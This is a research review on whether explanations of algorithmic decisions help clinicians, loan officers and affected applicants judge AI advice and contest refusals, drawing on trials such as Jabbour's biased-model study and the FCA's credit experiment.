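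Which predictions people saw mattered much more than what they were told. The set of 15 cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well people calibrated their trust from case to case, and the introduction accounted for about 3%. Practice didn't improve calibration, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which predictions were correct. The trivia players did find out how their AI teammates performed, and they improved over the tournament. When their two teammates disagreed, players picked the right one 27% of the time in early rounds and 75% in later rounds.

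### Why the results differ

The effort of checking explains the pattern best. Explanations helped in the mazes and on the LSAT questions, where people could check them against the problem, but not with the visual puzzles, where checking was hard. The evidence is fairly strong because Vasconcelos and colleagues varied this effort directly instead of comparing unrelated studies. On this account, a list of Shapley values is a poor aid for a loan officer. If the screen shows that high balances added 7.67 percentage points, the officer can confirm that the balances are high but not that 7.67 is a sensible number. A dated record of a missed payment would be more useful, because the officer could compare it with the applicant's bank statement.

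Even when AI advice is easy to check, people need something to add to it. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment knew when the AI was unsure, but they couldn't do better themselves. A loan officer who has seen the applicant's new employment contract is in a stronger position, provided the explanation shows that the model didn't use the contract.

Another account is that people take any explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. This fits the results on empty and long explanations, and it would explain why explanations sometimes make people follow right and wrong advice more often by similar amounts. But it can't be true of everyone, because people followed the readable house-price model no more closely than the black box. The two accounts are compatible, since someone who finds an explanation too hard to check may judge it by its length or fluency instead.

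The experiments also differ from real work in ways that could bias the results in either direction. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, who have less knowledge than a loan officer to help them catch errors. Participants also had little to lose by accepting advice carelessly. Zhang and colleagues, for example, paid 5 cents for a correct answer and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one.

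In other respects, the experiments made the task easier than lending. Behzad and colleagues told people after every case whether they had been right, whereas a loan officer may wait two years to learn whether a borrower defaults and seldom learns whether a refusal was right. AI errors were also common in the experiments, at 20% or 40% of cases, which gave people more reason to stay alert. These differences make it hard to predict from the experiments how much an explanation will help people at work.

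A lender can check whether explanations help its own loan officers by running the 100-case test on them. It could take old applications, plant a false debt or an outdated salary in 20 of them, and show explanations to only half of the officers. If the officers who see explanations accept more of the sound recommendations but also miss more of the planted errors, the explanations have made them more trusting but no better at telling good advice from bad.

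## Explanations in clinics, banks and public offices

Doctors, loan officers and caseworkers might make better use of explanations than the volunteers in most laboratory experiments. In trials with clinicians, however, explanations have usually added little to the effect of the AI's advice, and clinicians have often followed wrong advice even when it came with an explanation. Results from field experiments in lending are more favourable, especially when loan officers have plenty of other information to compare the explanations with.

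### Clinicians who used a deliberately biased model

In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a bad model. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

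The clinicians judged two patients without AI and six with a model's estimates. The model was reasonably accurate for three of the six, and the researchers had biased it for the other three. The trial's registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three biased models. One always gave patients with a body mass index of 30 or more a high chance of heart failure. Another did the same for pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and the third for COPD whenever the X-ray had a particular filter applied. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the estimates for the other two diagnoses were normal.

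About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. On their own, clinicians got 73% of the diagnoses right. The model changed that as follows:

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

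The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and the heatmaps recovered only about 2 of them. That gain was not statistically significant, and the true effect of the heatmaps could plausibly be anything from a further loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. These figures are averages across three diagnoses, and the model was biased on only one. If the whole loss fell on that diagnosis, clinicians' accuracy on it dropped by about 34 points.

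The heatmaps gave visible clues to the models' biases. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a heatmap from the model that associated old age with pneumonia. It highlights not the lungs but the collarbones and spine, where low bone density reveals a patient's age. The heart failure model's heatmaps highlighted body fat, Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, told Axios for *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). A clinician had to notice the odd location, work out what it implied about the model, and discount the estimate.

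These results are a problem for any rule that treats a reviewable explanation as protection against a faulty model, as the FDA's test for clinical software partly does. But Jabbour and colleagues tested only heatmaps, which show which areas of an image influenced the model's output but not what the model detected there. A sentence such as "this estimate is based mainly on the patient's age" might have worked better. The heatmaps also did no detectable harm, whereas some explanations in laboratory experiments made people follow wrong advice more often.

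### Other trials with clinicians

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 health professionals each. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count ignores effect sizes, and small studies can easily miss real effects, but the count gives no reason to expect a reliable benefit.

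Some studies found the same pattern as the 100-case example in the previous section. Explanations made clinicians accept more correct advice in two studies and lowered performance when the advice was wrong in three. One study found both effects. Expertise may help, since another study found that when the AI was uncertain, explanations helped experts but not non-experts.

Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings. The others were mostly surveys and simulations, without the risk to patients or the pressure of colleagues waiting for an answer. So there is little evidence of how explanations affect medical decisions in practice.

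A trial's average result can hide large differences between participants. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten UK clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without the model and 15.7 days with its estimate. It fell to 14.3 days when they also saw which parts of earlier scans the model had matched to the new one, but this further improvement was not significant. One clinician went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to 98%, while another went from 97% to 69%. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand predicted who would benefit, but with only ten participants they could have detected only a very strong predictor.

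The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates. The task was unusual for them, though, because they normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reports a similar result from a trial with 35 neurosurgeons. The surgeons were right about 82.5% of brain scans on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. Again, only the first improvement was significant. Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, describes a trial with a result more favourable to explanations. The trial deliberately included wrong recommendations, and clinicians who received explanations were better overall at accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones.

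Doctors can trust one explanation format more than another without making more accurate decisions with it. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, gave 22 general practitioners the same kind of diagnostic advice with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The doctors trusted highlighted text most and took longest with flowcharts, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. Accuracy was above 95% whether the AI was more or less reliable, so there was little room for any format to improve it.

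### Doctors with advice from language models

Language models can cite sources for their advice, which should make it easier to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians and a system that retrieves passages from dermatology guidelines and a textbook. The physicians answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the system's answer and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported the system's answer and could then change their own answers.

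Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Whether they changed their minds depended heavily on the citations:

| | A citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

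The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought a citation supported the answer, the system was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But some passages were on the right topic without establishing the answer, and physicians who took them as support usually gave up a correct diagnosis.

The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Some wrong answers may have been very plausible, which would have made both the answers and their citations more convincing. A trial that attached different citations to the same wrong answer could separate the effect of the citations from the effect of the answer's plausibility.

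Training doctors to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered recommendations. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the training reduced the harm from the errors.

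A follow-up trial gave doctors a second opinion on the AI's advice instead of more reasons for it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes 72 physicians with AI training who received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The trial tested both additions together, but the traffic light probably accounted for more of the improvement, because only it varied from case to case.

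### Loan officers

The best field evidence for explanations comes from lending. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) ran an experiment at a large Asian microloan company, varying how much information evaluators saw and whether they saw the model's explanations. Evaluators who had both extensive information and explanations significantly reduced the default rate and narrowed gender gaps, while those who had only one of these did not improve on the model alone.

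Lu and Zhang think the combination made evaluators reconsider the case. A factor in the explanation led them to other facts they had overlooked, some of which showed the model was wrong. For our applicant, "missed payment in May" might prompt an officer to check that month's bank statements, which could show that the payment arrived two days late because the applicant changed banks. An officer without the statements could not learn this from the explanation alone.

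In another field experiment, *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), the same two researchers and a colleague studied overrides. Lu describes the results in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Seeing the model's main reasons did not make evaluators disagree with it much more often, but their disagreements became more accurate. The useful disagreements came mainly when the model's reasons seemed to contradict each other. Evaluators rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones, though those who disagreed too often made worse decisions.

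This is the selective reliance that most laboratory experiments failed to produce. However, the two studies share authors, so it would be useful for other researchers to repeat them with other lenders.

Officers also contribute more when they know something the model doesn't. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) analysed small-business loans at a company whose officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more to profits when a decision involved more "soft" information, which is hard to put into numbers, such as an impression of how well the owner runs the business. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

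Incentives may also determine whether people read explanations. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI*, people acting as loan officers decided on real loans of $10,000. They were more likely to overrule the AI if an explanation showed that it had penalised a borrower for being female or non-white. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations. This avoidance faded when the researchers hid the demographic information or described the explanations as purely financial, which suggests that people were avoiding uncomfortable evidence of discrimination rather than trying to save time.

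### Employment counsellors and admissions staff

Explanations can mislead an experienced official who already has a view about which facts matter. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) introduced a predictive model to help counsellors at a public employment service. They argue that when an explanation names a factor that conflicts with a counsellor's beliefs, it draws attention to that factor and away from others. A counsellor who thinks age hardly matters might see "age: 52" at the top of the explanation, puzzle over it, and overlook the person's recent training course. The counsellor may also mistake the factor for a cause of unemployment when the model has found only a correlation.

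*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised field experiment on college admissions, in which arbitrary differences between the predictions of equally good models hardly changed experts' decisions. This is reassuring for an applicant who got a low score only because of the model the college happened to use. But if the experts gave the predictions little weight in general, they would also ignore some useful ones, and explaining the predictions would make little difference.

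### The case for validation instead of explanations

If explanations seldom help clinicians catch mistakes, hospitals might do better to test models more thoroughly. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued for this in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. A heatmap shows which part of an image mattered, but the doctor has to guess what the model detected there, and will tend to assume it was what a doctor would look for. The explanation method can also misrepresent the model. Ghassemi and colleagues concluded that developers can use explanations to look for faults, but that explanations can't reassure anyone that a particular prediction is correct. They recommended "rigorous internal and external validation" (quoted in Nicolson and colleagues) as a more direct route to safe models. External validation means testing the model on patients from other hospitals.

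The philosopher Alex London made a related argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because they had good evidence that it was effective. Many other treatments had convincing explanations but turned out to be useless or harmful. London therefore thinks we should ask for proof that a system is reliable for a specific use, and not insist on understanding how it works.

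*From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool, including whether the developers studied similar patients, what they compared the tool with, and what happens when the tool is wrong. None of the questions is about whether the tool can explain its output.

The Jabbour study supports this position. Clinicians who saw a heatmap mostly did not notice the pneumonia model's bias, but a validator would have found it quickly by comparing the model's estimates with the true diagnoses of patients over 80.

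### What validation misses

Validation measures how often a model is right across many people, so it can miss an error about one person. Even if 50 of our lender's 10,000 applicants had a stranger's debt in their files, the model could still be well calibrated overall. An officer or applicant who sees the debt listed as a reason can catch the mistake. The financial research institute SAFE argues that opaque credit scores make it harder for lenders, too, to notice and override a wrong score.

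A model can also pass its tests for the wrong reasons. DeGrave and colleagues found that models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on text markers and image borders instead of signs of disease in the lungs, according to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*. If the test images come from the same hospitals as the training images, the markers will predict the disease there too, so the model will look accurate. Testing it at a hospital with different markers would probably reveal a problem, but an explanation is needed to show that the model relies on the markers.

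People can spot wrong facts in an explanation more easily than misleading cues. An applicant can tell at once, without technical knowledge, that a debt isn't theirs. Recognising a misleading cue takes time and some understanding of models, which is why researchers found the COVID-19 markers while most of the clinicians in Jabbour's study missed the highlighted bones. Validators should therefore look for such cues before anyone uses the model, and the people who handle individual cases should see which facts it used.

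The comparison with aspirin is also imperfect for loan refusals. The EU's Court of Justice requires explanations so that people can contest decisions, and knowing that the model is right on average doesn't enable an applicant to do that.

### What a human reviewer needs

Several of the laws described earlier, including the GDPR, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act and Colorado's new act, depend on a person who can correct the software. Evidence from professionals suggests that an explanation alone won't make that person's review effective.

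Reviewers need time to check an AI's decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports that clinicians sometimes relied on AI too much under time pressure. A loan officer with 80 refusals to review in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each, which is enough to read a list of reasons but not to call an employer or a credit bureau. A lender that can't afford more staff could have officers review fewer cases and spend longer on each, starting with applicants who are near the approval threshold or who dispute a fact.

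Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the model. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found in an experiment that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information did. The microloan evaluators likewise needed extensive information before explanations helped them. A reviewer who sees only the 24% and the reasons for it can judge whether those reasons sound plausible, but the reasons for a mistaken refusal usually sound plausible too. With payslips, bank statements and the applicant's own account, the reviewer can check the reasons against other evidence.

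Staff need the authority to overrule the model in practice as well as formally. Lu recommends that banks define who makes the final decision and when that person may override the AI, then check how overrides affect both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. Pay can also affect whether staff use this authority. If an officer's bonus falls whenever a borrower they approved defaults, but not when they refuse someone who would have repaid, the officer's safest choice is to confirm every refusal.

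A regulator can't judge the quality of review from the number of overrides. Two officers might each reverse 10 of 100 refusals, but one may have found 10 wrong records while the other reversed 10 sound decisions. Chanda and colleagues recommend that evaluations of clinical systems report separately on cases where the system is wrong. A lender could similarly report how many of the refusals based on false or outdated facts were corrected by its reviewers, as a share of all such refusals. It could estimate this share by having a second team investigate a random sample of the refusals its reviewers confirmed.

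## Whether explanations earn the trust of the people decided about

The applicant can't overrule the 24% as a loan officer might, but has to decide whether the refusal seems fair, whether to contest it and whether to deal with the lender again. Explanations generally make people feel better informed and somewhat more trusting. They are less reliable at helping people recognise a bad decision. An organisation can also write them so that people trust a model they would otherwise reject.

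### Perceived fairness

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) compared four ways of explaining an automated decision. The first listed how much each fact about the person counted, and the second said how far each fact would have to change to alter the result. The third described a similar past customer, and the fourth gave statistics for people of the same age, sex or income. Every decision went against the person, for example by denying them a loan or cheap car insurance.

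The style of explanation made little difference to how fair 325 people thought the decisions were when each person saw only one style or no explanation. It mattered more when 65 other people saw all four styles applied to the same person. They rated the comparison with a past customer lowest, particularly against the style that described what would have to change for a different decision. Most refused applicants receive one letter and can't compare styles, so a lender probably can't make its decisions seem much fairer by changing the style alone.

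The amount of information seems to matter more. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, showed 397 people two refused loan applications each, with one of four levels of explanation. People rated how well the explanation informed them and how trustworthy the system was, on scales from 1 to 5:

| What people saw | Adequately informed | Trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
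| Only the refusal | 2.71 | 3.01 |
| The facts the model used | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| Also a ranking of their importance | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| Also three changes that would each have led to approval | 3.68 | 3.51 |

The full explanation raised trust by half a point. Most of that came from the ranking. The three counterfactuals added only 0.08, which was not statistically significant. More detail also gave people more to object to. The facts included the applicant's gender, and one participant who thought this unfair complained that they didn't know how much gender had counted.

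All four groups saw the same model, so the experiment can't show whether the same explanations would have raised trust in a worse model too. The participants were also judging a decision to refuse a stranger a loan, and people who had been refused one themselves might be harder to satisfy.

### The effect of a favourable outcome

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, measured how much people's ratings of an algorithm's fairness depend on whether its decision benefits them. They told 579 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, that an algorithm had assessed them for a qualification giving access to better-paid work, but the researchers chose who passed at random. Workers who failed rated the algorithm's fairness 1.04 points lower on a seven-point scale than workers who passed. Being told that the algorithm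 made far more errors for some groups than others, such as 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men, lowered the rating by only 0.41 points.

Some workers also read that the organisation published details of the algorithm, and others that it published nothing. Publishing details made no significant difference overall and didn't reduce the effect of failing, but it lowered ratings of the biased algorithm by about half a point more than ratings of the unbiased one. The workers never received an explanation of their own result, so this was a weak test of explanations.

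A lender could easily mistake the effect of outcomes for the effect of its letters. Suppose approved applicants rate its fairness at 5 and refused applicants at 4. If the lender approves 60% of applicants, the average rating is 4.6. If it loosens its threshold and approves 80%, the average rises to 4.8, and a new letter introduced in the same month would appear to have caused the increase. To test the letter, the lender would have to send the old and new versions at random and compare ratings only among refused applicants.

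### What job applicants choose

Ratings don't show what people would give up to get an explanation. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between pairs of hiring systems with randomly assigned features. Each feature changed the chance that people would choose a system as follows:

| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
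|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent audit for bias | 6.8 |

People wanted explanations, but they cared roughly twice as much about having a human decide. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes research in which explanations significantly narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions, so explanations and human decision-makers may partly substitute for each other.

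These choices were hypothetical, and respondents gave up nothing to get any of the features. In reality an appeal takes time, and an employer can call almost any explanation "meaningful". About 8% of the job seekers doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that used it, so a lender can't infer from a steady flow of applications that people trust its model.

### Whether people contest the right decisions

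The largest experiment on contesting credit decisions comes from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to imagine being the applicant in five cases and to accept or challenge each decision. The researchers warned participants that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for correct answers.

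Three of the five decisions were wrongful refusals. In one, the algorithm's data included a debt-collection account that the applicant's own profile showed did not exist. In another, the algorithm refused someone with an income of £180,000 solely because of a debt-collection account. In the third, it ignored an income of £280,000. One group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm, and the others learned more about how it worked:

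| | All available data | Factors used and their importance | Factors, with averages and sources | The same, with the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the false record | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Challenged the reliance on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the ignored income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Thought the information sufficient | 62% | 74% | 75% | 78% |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

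(The last three columns are approximate, because the researchers reported rounded differences from the first.)

People who learned more about the algorithm felt better informed and more confident, but they were worse at noticing that its reasoning was poor. The explanation that the largest number of people found sufficient was the worst for detecting bad reasoning. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule may have checked whether the algorithm had followed it instead of asking whether it was sensible. Or the extra information may have made the errors harder to spot.

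More than nine in ten people caught the false record, whichever kind of explanation they were given. This result is much more encouraging, because our applicant with a stranger's debt faces the same kind of error. However, people in the experiment had the true and false records in front of them and could challenge the decision with a click. Every group also got an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much explanations help compared with none.

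Noticing an error is easier than understanding the process. The algorithm's role was to compare applicants with similar people and flag risky ones for manual review. Only 46% of the group that saw all the data described this correctly, as did about 34% of those who saw the exact rule.

### Real notices and corrections

There is much less evidence about real notices. In a survey of US lenders by the scoring company VantageScore, almost half said unclear explanations frustrated their customers, and a third thought clearer language would help, according to CNNMoney (2014). Only 10% translated the explanations into Spanish. The survey is old and records lenders' opinions, so it doesn't measure how many applicants misunderstood their notices. GAO's *Credit Reporting Literacy* (2005), a US government survey of 1,578 consumers, found that people understood the basics of credit reporting and disputes.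 But someone can know that a dispute process exists and still not understand what "proportion of balances to limits" means in a letter.

Many people have something to correct. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, 262 of 1,001 participants found at least one potential error in their credit reports. The researchers encouraged them to dispute errors that might affect their credit standing. Refused applicants usually have no one to encourage them, so fewer of them probably check, although they have more reason to.

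A person may also understand the problem and dispute it without success. Ejaz (2021) told the US Congress about Victoria Ross, whose credit report showed a balance of about $1,200 that she had already paid. When she looked for a car loan, the mistake led to interest rates she could not afford. She filed several disputes, but the credit bureau TransUnion corrected the report only after the organisation Consumer Reports contacted it. People whose disputes get an answer may not understand it. CFPB's *Credit disputes* reports that examiners found card companies sending unclear notices of the results.

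None of this shows how many people appeal after a refusal notice, or whether a better notice would lead more of them to appeal. A lender could test this by sending each refused applicant one of two versions at random, then counting the records it corrects and the refusals it reverses for each version. The number of complaints would be a poor measure, because a confusing notice could produce more complaints and fewer corrections.

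### Explanations that win unearned trust

A summary of a model can closely match the model's decisions while using different facts, so it can hide the facts people would most object to. For example, it might mention postcodes when the model uses ethnicity.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether such a summary would win people's trust. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most wanted it to consider earlier time in jail and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, along with three summaries that each matched at least 97% of its decisions. They showed 41 of the students either the model or one summary, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

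| What students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| A summary with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 10% |
| A summary with none of these four | 70% |
| A summary with jail and missed court dates only | 88% |

The groups were small, but the differences between them were very large. The students were careful enough to reject the model whenever they could see that it used race and gender. Six others could ask for explanations of how the model treated people of different races or genders, and only one of them trusted it. An applicant is easier to mislead than these students, who saw a summary of the whole model and knew something about bail.

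A company also has a motive to mislead. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a 2021 review, reports early evidence that when an organisation's algorithms seem unfair, its reputation suffers and people become more willing to leave it.

A refusal letter can mislead someone without any special software. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a lender could give an innocuous reason when the real basis was a protected characteristic. The customer might even be pleased with the letter. In *The explanation dialogues*, a study of experts' views on GDPR explanations (2025), one participant thought that explaining how to improve one's creditworthiness "seems great to make a customer happy" but found it no help in assessing discrimination.

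Leaving out some of the reasons for a decision can also mislead people. Suppose a public office refuses someone a benefit because their savings are too high, they haven't lived in the area long enough and a form is missing. If the letter mentions only the form, the person may reapply with it and be refused again. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) recommends that explanations of eligibility decisions name every reason or say that more than one applies. A lender whose model uses hundreds of inputs can't list them all, but it can add that correcting the listed problems may not be enough for approval.

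### Reasons owed out of respect

On one view, explanations shouldn't be judged by whether they raise trust. A lender or public office that refuses someone has power over them and should be able to justify its use of that power to them. If it gives no reasons, it treats the applicant as a file to process, not as someone who might be able to respond. It owes them reasons even if the reasons make them angry or the decision stays the same. The due process argument is similar. The Houston teachers needed to be able to check the scores that threatened their jobs, whether or not doing so would have increased their trust in the model.

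An explanation meant to show respect must meet a stricter standard than one meant to earn trust. A soothing but false reason can earn a person's trust, but it doesn't show them respect, because it gives them nothing real to answer.

The hiring experiment provides some evidence that people care about more than correcting mistakes. If they valued appeals only for correcting mistakes, they should value them more in a system that makes more mistakes. But raising the rate of wrongful rejections from 10% to 30% hardly changed how much they valued an appeal or an explanation. Wang and colleagues note that this could have other causes, such as applicants doubting that appeals work in a system that errs so often. Even if people do want reasons for their own sake, whether anyone owes them reasons depends on the moral argument.

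Honest reasons can themselves seem disrespectful, which is a harder problem for this view. Some of the 19 people Binns and colleagues interviewed objected to any judgment based on how other people had behaved. One called it "simply reducing a human being to a percentage". Our applicant's 24% is this kind of judgment, and a clearer letter would only make that more obvious. Someone with this objection wants a different way of deciding, perhaps by a person who considers their circumstances.

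### Reasons as a formality

Critics reply that giving reasons can become a formality that protects a bad system. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year and sends each of them a letter that accurately explains the decision. If 50 contest the decision and win, the lender can point to its letters and its appeals process while the other 950 go without loans. The refused applicants have to find the lender's mistakes themselves. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that even a transparent process can't make the results legitimate if one group keeps getting unfavourable outcomes.

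Some researchers who favour explanations share part of this concern. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that explanations should support the right to contest a decision rather than be treated as ends in themselves. She concludes that they should also cover why the organisation built and deployed the system. With that information, an applicant could question whether the lender should be using the model at all, which they could not do with only a list of debts and missed payments.

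Advice on getting the next loan may not help someone contest the last refusal either. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes contesting as backward-looking, because it aims to change a past decision, and as dependent on suitable legal protections. Our applicant can act on "Repay €1,001", but it gives them no grounds for saying the lender was wrong.

Accurate letters can't show that a system is fair, as the critics say, but withholding the reasons would leave any discrimination just as hidden and would also hide the stranger's debt. The critics' objection is much stronger when an organisation offers explanations instead of checking its results across many people. Applicants might not object to that, because the job seekers valued an explanation almost twice as much as a bias audit, even though an audit is far more likely to reveal discrimination.
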